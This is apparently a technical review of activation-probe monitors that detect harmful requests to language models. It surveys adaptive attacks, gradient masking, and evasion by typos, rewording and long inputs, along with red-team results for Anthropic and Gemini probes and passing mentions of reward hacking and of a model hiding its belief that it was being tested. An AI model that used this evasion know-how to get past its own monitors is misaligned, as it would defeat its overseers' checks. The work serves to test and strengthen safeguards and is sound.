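Attacks on nonlinear detectors have been studied for longer in image classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarially altered images. Their tests were adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew the safeguard and optimised against it. They evaded all ten methods. Five provided no extra robustness, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

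One of the ten detectors resembles an activation monitor. Its developers attached a small neural network to the inner layers of an image classifier, and it detected 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that ignored the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the altered images but also flagged 28% of normal ones. When they optimised the attack to fool both the classifier and the detector, they evaded detection completely. The average change to the image had to be 34% larger than without the detector, but it was still invisible. That increase is smaller than the 41% that a second orthogonal monitor with the same margin adds in the linear calculation.

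Another detector is even closer to a monitor over several directions. It applied PCA to each of several layers, put a linear classifier on each result, and rejected an image if any classifier flagged it. Its developers reported that the first classifier alone caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested it with a stronger attack that didn't target this detector. On handwritten digits, the first classifier caught 62% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 37% of normal images. The false alarms from the different layers added up, and the full system rejected 92% of normal digits and 98% of normal images in a harder dataset.

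A third case shows why a developer should find out what a detector is measuring. Digit images altered by attacks differed from normal ones in the directions along which normal digits varied least. The difference came from the image borders, which are almost always black in that dataset and which the attacks happened to change slightly. The difference disappeared on a dataset of ordinary photographs. An attacker who knew about the borders could probably have left them alone. Likewise, a direction that separates known jailbreaks from ordinary requests may reflect how people wrote those jailbreaks rather than a feature that any new jailbreak must have.

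By 2020, nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences published at major conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the original claims. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried.

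The developers had often reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Many of the defences were complicated, but most of their protection came from only one or two parts, so attacking those parts was enough. One of the thirteen combined several models trained to differ from one another, which is similar to using several probes. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive tests cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. A monitor over several directions should therefore be tested with an attack designed to lower all the scores at once, because an attack designed for a single probe is not an adequate test.

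After more than a decade of work, no defence for image models combines practical robustness, formal guarantees and the ability to work at scale, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Language-model defences have also failed strong adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that these defences are usually evaluated less well than image classifiers were a decade earlier, because many developers test only against a fixed list of old attacks. These failures do not prove that a robust detector is impossible, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas they tested might still help in another form.

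### Masked gradients

An attack can also fail because of its own limits rather than the strength of the defence. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, and some defences make the gradient unreliable but leave the classifier vulnerable. This is called gradient masking, and it happened with Inception v3.

Suppose a developer rounds an activation's component along r to the nearest whole number before comparing it with a threshold of 2.5. A harmful request has a component of 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the monitor flags it. Small changes to the component leave the rounded score at 3, so the gradient is zero and a test that relies on following the gradient finds no way to evade the monitor. But lowering the component by slightly more than 0.1 still evades it, which is the same change that would be needed without rounding.

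In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted by one conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, mainly by replacing the unusable gradient with an approximation. One of the other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks made during training. It still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, compared with 0% to 9% for most of the seven that masked their gradients.

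Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking. One is that an attacker who can't see the model's internals does better than one who can, since the extra information should never make an attack worse. Others are that random guessing finds successful changes that a gradient-based attack missed, or that allowing much larger changes doesn't help. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a different one.

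These signs can reveal a bad test, but a bad test may show none of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that add random noise. Researchers had started to treat the list of signs as sufficient, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not cover every case.

For language models, this problem arises even without an unusual defence. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount, and gradients give only rough guidance about which words to change. If an automated search finds no text that evades a monitor, the search may have been weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends including human attackers in evaluations, since people regularly find jailbreaks that automated methods miss. It also helps to let the tester change activations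 directly. If this attack fails too, the tester should suspect masking before concluding that the monitor is robust.

### Control over text and not activations

The strongest reason to doubt that these results carry over is that users of a hosted model control only the words, which the model turns into activations. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any point in the space that the classifier reads. They acknowledge that a real attacker must submit a legitimate object, such as an email, and that finding one with the desired features is generally difficult. This is even harder for a language model, because it computes the features through many layers. Mishra and colleagues prove that prompts almost surely cannot reproduce steered activations exactly. A point just past the thresholds of 16 monitors may be only 4m away and still have no prompt that produces activations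 near it.

The difference can also favour the attacker. An attack on an image counts as a success only if the change is too small to notice, but users of a language model can rewrite a request completely, translate it, or spread it over several messages. Any of these could move the activation much further than m√k. Some short moves in activation space may be impossible to make with text, even though a single sentence may be enough for a long one. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that rewording alone can weaken monitors that seemed almost perfect on familiar requests.

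For an attacker who rewords text, the number of attempts needed may be a better measure of difficulty than distance. Suppose that one in ten rewordings gets past a single monitor. If 16 monitors failed independently, only one rewording in 10¹⁶ would get past them all, a much larger improvement than the fourfold increase in distance. If they all failed on the same rewordings, the rate would stay at one in ten. Orthogonal weights do not guarantee independent failures, since one change of wording can lower many scores at once. A developer can estimate the actual rate only by trying many rewordings and counting how often the monitors fail together.

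### Withheld feedback and limited queries

Lowd and Meek's theorems, like Nelson and colleagues', assume that the attacker sees the classifier's decision on every query. The operator of a hosted model doesn't have to reveal its monitor's decisions. If the monitor silently flags conversations for later review, the user can't tell which wording got past it, but the model may already have given a harmful answer by the time of the review.

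Early research on spam supports withholding feedback. In a second paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied spammers who add innocent words to a message. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words without feedback did not work against a naive Bayes filter.

Carlini and Wagner got less encouraging results. They trained two copies of the detector that read inner layers, each on half of the data, and used only one copy to design attacks on the other. Even low-confidence attacks evaded the unseen detector 84% of the time, and attacks with somewhat larger changes did so 98% of the time. The attacker had full access to the image classifier, though. Someone attacking a monitor on an open-weight model would be in much the same position, because they could run the model, collect its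 activations and train a substitute probe. Outsiders can't do this with a model whose weights are secret.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, adds that no attacker starts with zero knowledge, because anyone who uses a system knows roughly what it is for and what data its developers probably used. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) therefore tests its secret-key monitor against attackers who know the method but can neither see the key nor query the monitor. Its results would not cover a service that visibly blocks each flagged request, because attackers could query the monitor by sending requests and seeing which ones are blocked.

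An operator who reveals decisions can still limit the number of queries. The spam attacks took a median of at least 9,000 queries, and few services would tolerate thousands of flagged requests from one account. However, those attacks were designed to find a message close to the minimal cost, whereas someone seeking harmful help needs only one request that works. If an operator bans an account after 20 flagged requests, and each rewording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the user has an 88% chance of success before the ban. With a 1% chance per rewording, this falls to 18%.

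A ban also does little if attackers can open new accounts or share a wording that works. Changing the monitor regularly would make shared wordings less useful. Nelson and colleagues prove their theorems for a fixed classifier and leave open whether an attacker could do as well against one that adapts to the queries. Lowd and Meek also ask whether knowledge of the current filter would still help against a later one.

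### Keeping the harmful content useful

An attacker who alters an image succeeds once the classifier mislabels it, but an attacker who gets a request past a monitor still needs the model to give a useful harmful answer. Biggio and Roli describe the same constraint for malicious software, which has to keep working after an attacker disguises it.

This constraint can make evasion more expensive. Suppose that only changes within some subspace leave the answer useful, and let P be the projection onto it. The attacker can use only the part of w that lies in that subspace, so evading a single linear monitor costs

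m / ‖Pw‖

instead of m / ‖w‖. If a quarter of the squared length of w lies in the subspace, the cost doubles, which is as much as a developer would gain from four orthogonal monitors of equal margin that the attacker could change freely. If none of it does, the attacker cannot evade the monitor without spoiling the answer. A direction that carries information the model needs for the harmful task is therefore worth more than one that merely tends to accompany harmful requests.

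The refusal direction is a poor choice to monitor by this standard, because a model can give harmful answers without it. Reducing the activations' component along it also helps a user get past refusal, so a user trying to get an answer is also working to evade the monitor.

A direction for harmfulness looks more promising, but the model may not need it to produce a harmful answer. Shah and colleagues ablated 55 such directions but did not test whether the remaining harmful answers were still as useful, so their result does not settle this. To find out whether evading the monitor makes harmful answers less useful, a developer would have to edit activations to lower the monitor's score and then measure the quality of those answers.

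## How activation monitors have performed

Anthropic and Google have both published tests of probes as safeguards for models in public use. The probes take very little compute to run, and both companies got their best results by combining them with a separate classifier. But simple probes failed badly on long inputs. Other researchers found that a few typing errors or an unfamiliar source of data can make a probe miss many harmful requests. Most of these failures had little to do with how many directions the probe measured.

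### Probes compared with separate classifiers

An operator can guard a hosted model with a classifier, a second language model that reads and scores each conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, compares such classifiers with linear probes. Both kinds of monitor look for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They score the response as the model writes it, taking the user's request into account.

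The probe joins a token's activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into a single vector and computes a linear score from it. During training, the researchers averaged this score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not set off an alarm. In use, a moving average that favours recent tokens serves the same purpose.

Training is harder than usual because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score the exchange before it is finished. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful later. An ordinary training loss would push the probability of harm for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the loss at each token t by

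wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, the value they used, three tokens scoring −3, 0 and 3 get weights of 0.2%, 4.7% and 95.0%. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then hardly affects training, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

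The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses. The training data included no exchanges from these red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe also beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5.

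A probe that reads all layers still measures a single direction, but in a much longer vector, so it can combine weak signals from different parts of the model. The benefit of reading all layers is therefore not evidence that a monitor needs several scores. Such a probe also takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for one on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

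The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though the paper gives no figure. Setting all the thresholds on WildChat would not prevent this. Its everyday conversations probably include few questions about chemistry or biology, so a monitor can have a low false-alarm rate overall and still often flag harmless questions from chemists.

The 1.4% figure may also be too low. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even near the end of a harmful answer. The attacks were a fixed set that nobody had designed to evade this probe.

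### Combining a probe with a classifier

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave much better protection than either alone, while averaging the two separate classifiers helped only a little. The probe and the larger classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, which suggests that the probe and the larger classifier had fewer mistakes in common. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the test attacks, which slightly favours the combinations. However, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

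In their final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Red-teamers also attacked this system and three earlier ones directly:

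| System | Relative cost | Red-team attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier followed by a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

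A serious vulnerability is an attack that works on more than five of eight test questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. No attack on the final system produced answers that detailed for all eight questions.

The final system clearly saves computation, and it held up well through more than 1,700 hours of attacks. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to show that the system is harder to break than the earlier ones. If it were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the system before it, they would still have found at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time.

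### Very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports tests of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. The probes read the user's input at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens that combined a harmful request with a large amount of code. They chose thresholds on separate data, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

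| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | False alarms on multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
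| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The first probe missed nearly all the long attacks because it averaged its scores over every token. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2, but with 900,000, it is almost exactly −1.

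The second probe in the table is trained the same way but uses the highest value of a moving average. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so a linear direction could still detect them. However, it raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts and on three quarters of harmless conversations about security. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only 61 of these conversations, so the three-quarters figure is imprecise.

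Monitors that take the maximum score across all tokens raise more false alarms on long inputs, because each additional token could cross the threshold by accident. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The version that the researchers selected for further tests first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then has ten heads, each of which computes a value vⱼ and a weight αⱼ for every token j. Within each window of ten tokens, it takes the weighted average

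Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

and it keeps the result from the highest-scoring window. This prevents distant text from diluting a harmful passage, while the averaging reduces isolated peaks. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

Adding long prompts to the training data of an ordinary attention probe worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither remedy solved multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful intent emerges over several messages. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them.

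The Gemini researchers also found that combining the probe with a language model produced a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. They weighted the error by how serious each kind of mistake was. The combined system used the probe's decision when the score was clearly high or low, and sent the remaining cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Ordinary typos

A probe can also fail on short messages that aren't meant to deceive it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious messages, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. Their basic linear probe read the activation at the last token of the user's message. They added small errors to the test messages, such as a mistyped letter, a stray capital or the wrong final punctuation mark. The errors changed an average of 3.3 characters per message,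 mostly near the end.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious messages that the probe detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so its miss rate rose more than fivefold. Adjusting the threshold could not restore the original performance. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who checked only that figure would hardly have noticed the loss.

David and colleagues explain the failure by how a typo changes activations. In the three models they examined, a mistyped letter turned the activation at that token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, with almost no change in its length. If an activation of length R turns by an angle θ, it moves a distance of

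2R sin(θ/2)

and a linear probe's score changes by at most ‖w‖ times that distance. A turn of 50 degrees moves the activation by 0.85R. Ten tokens after a typo, the turn in Llama's activations was typically about 4.7 degrees, which moves them by only 0.08R. A probe at the last token is therefore most vulnerable to errors near the end of the message.

The researchers trained a small neural network on the same token's activations to check whether the linear probe was too simple. It lost 12.5 percentage points, about as many as the linear probe. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the drop to 0.9 points, and the probes that used the whole message lost at most 0.5. In this case, the choice of tokens mattered much more than the probe's complexity.

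Using the whole message did not always make a probe more robust. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a neural-network probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the linear probe at the last token lost 6.9. Probes that gave some tokens more weight, or used only the highest scores, lost about 4 points.

The best remedy for the linear probe was to append a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activation at its end. The model processes this text on a separate branch, which the system then discards, so it does not affect the answer. After retraining at this position, the probe lost only 0.6 points when messages contained typos near the end, compared with 3.7 points when it was trained on misspelt messages without being moved. David and colleagues tested these probes at only one layer of one model, so the losses may differ elsewhere.

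### Unfamiliar data

Changing the source of the messages hurt the probes' performance more than adding typos did. David and colleagues repeatedly held one dataset out of training and tested the probes on it. Across five probe designs, the AUROC fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, before they added any typos.

On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the linear probe detected only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false-positive rate, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset. The appended text raised this to 47.2%. The original 97.4% therefore measures how well the probe works on new messages from familiar sources, and is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack.

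A probe can fail on new data for several reasons, and a low detection rate alone doesn't show which one applies. The new messages may shift all the scores, so that only the threshold is wrong. The relevant information may appear at different tokens, or along a direction that the probe does not measure. The probe may also have learned an accidental feature of its training data.

### Inputs chosen to evade a monitor

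The Gemini researchers had a language model rewrite short attacks as stories, then checked that the responses to them were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 8.6% of the ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks. The rewriting did not target any particular probe, so an attack that did might work better. A more complicated procedure, which revised each attack after feedback, was not much more effective. The researchers say their monitoring methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

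In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) makes a theoretical argument about safeguards that act only when an activation at a chosen layer falls outside a region representing harmless requests. These safeguards cannot respond to a harmful request whose activation lies inside the region, and checking again at every token does not help as long as the activations stay there.

This conclusion follows from the definition, so the practical question is whether users can write such requests. Mitra tested several defences on seven models and also tried inputs written to evade a probe. According to a November 2026 correction, errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The experiments therefore don't show how much such attacks reduce detection, or whether some models are more vulnerable than others.

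Measuring more dimensions can shrink the harmless region. Suppose harmless activations lie between −1 and 1 in each of three coordinates, and a harmful request is at (0.5, 0.5, 9). A monitor that checks only the first two coordinates would pass the request, but one that checks all three would catch it. If the request were at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), checking every coordinate at that layer and token would not catch it. Mitra proposes reading activations after the model has begun to answer, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does.

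### Failures that more dimensions could repair

Additional directions help only if the monitor is not measuring something it needs. The four main causes of failure have different signs and different remedies:

| Cause | Sign | Would more dimensions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing direction | A new probe at the same token detects the missed requests, but no single direction detects both the old and the new ones well | Yes, given examples of the missed requests |
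| Poor threshold | Harmful requests still score above harmless ones, but many fall below the alarm level | No |
| Wrong token position | New probes at that token also fail, while probes at other tokens work | No, unless the added dimensions come from other tokens |
| Shift in data | Performance falls on a new source of requests | Only if the shift has exposed a missing direction |

A poor threshold clearly caused the monitoring failure on Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models. The failure on misspelt messages came mainly from probing the wrong token, since a more complex probe at the same token did no better. The Gemini researchers' probe failed on long inputs because it averaged the tokens' scores, and combining the scores differently caught most of the attacks it had missed.

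A missing direction is the most likely explanation for Cho and colleagues' results on answer correctness, although more varied training data helped there without extra dimensions. Extra dimensions help little if the training data contain no examples of what the probe misses, because nothing in training then determines which way they should point.

The Gemini tests also include a more direct comparison, because each head of an attention probe computes its own score. Doubling the heads in the selected design from 10 to 20 did not improve it. The weighted error rose from 2.6% to 2.7%, and the share of long attacks missed rose from 3.0% to 5.2%. In another design, which adds up each head's highest score anywhere in the prompt, the 20-head version raised false alarms on 82.1% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for the standard version. The error bars are wide enough that the small differences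 mean little, but adding more scores evidently does not guarantee a better monitor.

### How far developers rely on activation monitors

Developers also want to detect misconduct by the model itself. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models' internals, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score on a task. It may be hard to build such detectors without training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers.

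Other monitors do not require developers to choose directions in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions can include things that nobody trained a probe to find. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful.

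Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read a model's activations. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. But many monitoring techniques are new, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

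Anthropic's system for detecting weapons requests nevertheless depends heavily on its probe. In the December 2025 trial, the system passed about 94.5% of traffic on the probe's score alone, without a check by the separate classifier.

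## Building and testing a monitor that covers several directions

When a probe alone clears most of a service's traffic, as in Anthropic's trial, anything its developers did not train it to detect is likely to pass unchecked. A monitor with several directions can cover more kinds of misuse, but each added direction either causes more false alarms or requires higher thresholds. Developers therefore have to decide which kinds of misuse need their own direction. They also have to collect examples, choose where to read activations, fit and combine the probes, set thresholds and test the result. They have to repeat most of this work whenever the model changes.

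### Deciding what to detect

Detecting harmful requests is a different task from detecting harmful answers, because a model can refuse a harmful request. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each task on Llama 3.1 8B. When a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused, the request probe correctly gave a high score (0.998) and the answer probe correctly gave a low one (0.069). An operator needs the request probe to find people who attempt misuse and the answer probe to stop harmful answers.

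The answer probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It predicted unsafe answers with an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 on three other models. It still reached 0.973 on Llama when tested only on harmful requests, so it was doing more than detecting harmful requests. Language models judged which answers were unsafe, so these figures measure agreement with those judges.

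Whether a question is a violation can depend on who is asking. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) built monitors for assistants with access to private records. An insurance agent may see a patient's policy details and latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history, which the patient's doctor may need. The developer therefore has to write down which information each kind of user may receive before collecting any data.

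### Collecting examples of each kind

The next step is to list the kinds of conversation in which the behaviour could occur and collect examples of each. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many examples this takes for three concepts, each with four to six kinds of conversation. The concepts were high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction.

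For any one kind, a typical probe made half of its eventual improvement after only 7 to 11 synthetic examples of that kind, whichever concept it was learning. In the learning curves that Checkervarty fitted, n examples bring a share of

1 / (1 + (m/n)ᶜ)

of the improvement, where m is the number that brings half and c controls the steepness. If c is 1, reaching 90% takes nine times as many examples as reaching half, or about 60 to 100 per kind.

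How well probes transferred from one kind of example to another varied by concept. When Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested them on the others, the median AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. With real conversations, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. A developer can run this test on synthetic data before seeing any real traffic. If transfer is poor, the training data needs examples of every kind, but one probe trained on all of them may still work.

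Probes also learn accidental differences between the classes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for malicious inputs scored above 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe meant to recognise test questions mislabelled more than 94% of ordinary requests written in benchmark format as tests. Training on pairs that separated format from context fixed this. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama.

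Matched examples make such shortcuts less useful. Most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies give each prompt one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, security experts collected harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

The monitor also has to be tested on new data. Li and colleagues found that their original experiments had used the same requests for training and testing, so they repeated them with all versions of each request in either the training set or the test set. The Gemini researchers went further and tested on a different kind of data. They chose thresholds on a validation set whose ordinary harmless data contained no coding prompts, then used only coding prompts for the ordinary harmless data in the test set.

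### Choosing layers and tokens

Different threats can be easiest to detect in different layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest signs of jailbreaks in early layers, of harmful content in middle layers, and of backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) in late layers. This supports reading several layers, as Anthropic's probe does, but such a probe has many more weights to train. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation would need about 188,000 weights.

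A developer whose monitor reads only some layers should choose them using data kept out of the final test. *TrajGuard* (2026) selects eight layers using a set of jailbreaks that shares no prompts or attack templates with its test set.

In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, moving the probe from the best token position in the prompt to the best one in the answer changed the AUROC for unsafe behaviour by less than 0.01. But an average like this can hide specific weaknesses, such as the sensitivity to typos that David and colleagues found at the last token. Adding an instruction to classify the input can also help. *Prompted to Discriminate* found that this made the classes easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels in the instruction had no meaning.

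For attacks spread over several messages, Das and Fioretto train a probe w on the change in the activation from one turn to the next, and add up its scores. If hₜ is the activation after turn t, the total is

w·(h₁ − h₀) + … + w·(hₜ − hₜ₋₁) = w·(hₜ − h₀)

The intermediate activations cancel, so the total depends on how far the conversation has moved along w, not on the route it took. In the insurance scenario, this method detected every attack within three turns, but the test included only about 40. In a harder test, where attackers split a harmful request into questions that looked harmless, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%.

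### One probe per category

Das and Fioretto also provide the best evidence for separate probes. They trained a general harmfulness probe on 2,000 attacks and 2,000 harmless prompts, then applied it to requests for private insurance data. It classified at most 65% of them correctly at any layer, compared with 50% for guessing. A different threshold would not have helped much, because the probe gave violations and acceptable requests almost the same scores.

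They then compared privacy probes for two assistants, one that handles insurance claims and one that schedules interviews. The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer. This is weaker evidence for using separate probes, since regression can find different directions even in similar data, as it did in Jalal-Kamali's study. Applying each probe to the other assistant's requests would be a more direct test.

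Developers can also build a monitor for a new setting by combining existing probes. Das and Fioretto trained a probe for each type of private information, using prompts that asked for it and prompts that didn't. In most of the later layers, a weighted combination of the probes for forbidden information classified more than 93.5% of insurance requests correctly, with a maximum of 98.2%. An assistant with different privacy rules could use a different combination.

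Probes trained directly on the insurance data were even more accurate, at close to 100%, but this probably overstates how well they handle new requests. The dataset combines about 80 prompts with 200 patient profiles, and the researchers only made sure that no combination appeared in both the training and test data. The same prompt could therefore appear in both, paired with different patients.

With separate probes, an operator can see which category triggered an alarm, and a developer can retrain one probe without changing the others. But when the categories share a direction, as they nearly did for Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes, most of the probes add little coverage, and each can still cause its own false alarms.

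### Polytope probes

A developer who doesn't know the categories in advance can train several probes jointly and let training divide the harmful examples among them. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced this design as the Safety Polytope. A polytope is a region with flat sides, and each probe defines one side of the region that the monitor leaves unflagged.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a version with K probes, each of which computes a score zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. The monitor flags a token if any score is above zero. During fitting, a harmless token contributes a loss of

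max(0, 1 + z₁) + … + max(0, 1 + z_K)

so every probe has to score it at −1 or lower. The procedure assigns each harmful token to one probe j, and the token contributes a loss proportional to

max(0, 1 − zⱼ)

so only that probe has to score it at 1 or higher.

Suppose harmless activations have h = 0 along some direction, and harmful ones have h = 2 or h = −2. Two probes with scores h − 1 and −h − 1 together fit these data perfectly. Both score the harmless activations at −1, and each scores one of the harmful groups at 1. A single linear probe can't do this, because its score at 0 is the average of its scores at 2 and −2. If it flags both harmful groups, it flags the harmless one too.

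The probes may come to match meaningful categories without labels. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) notes that this happened with the original Safety Polytope, whose sides specialised in different kinds of harm. It also finds that a cone-shaped boundary tends to work better than flat sides when a category's harmful activations point in similar directions.

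### One probe compared with sixteen

For the K-probe version, researchers compared one linear probe with sixteen nonlinear ones on models they had not yet trained. The two setups separated harmful from harmless activations about equally well, so the extra probes added little to detection.

The researchers mainly used the probes to train models. At each step, the model wrote answers, and training pushed its activations towards the unflagged side of every probe. Training also kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. The researchers then updated the probes on the changed model and repeated the process. They measured honesty as the share of answers under pressure that did not contradict the model's stated beliefs, and harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The Llama model started with its refusals ablated.

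| Probes used for training | Honesty, Qwen3 14B | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Sixteen linear probes | 0.75 | – | – |
| Sixteen nonlinear probes | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Sixteen probes did better in each comparison, but the evidence is thin. The honesty test had 100 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers also used those prompts to choose the best version of each model. The harmfulness figures come from only 40 prompts. When the researchers fitted new probes from scratch after each step, one probe did better than sixteen on Llama, with harmfulness of 0.10 compared with 0.22. On Mistral, changing the number of nonlinear probes from 1 to 64 made little difference. Some of the reduction in harmfulness came from incoherent answers, especially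 on Mistral.

### Curved boundaries and shared subspaces

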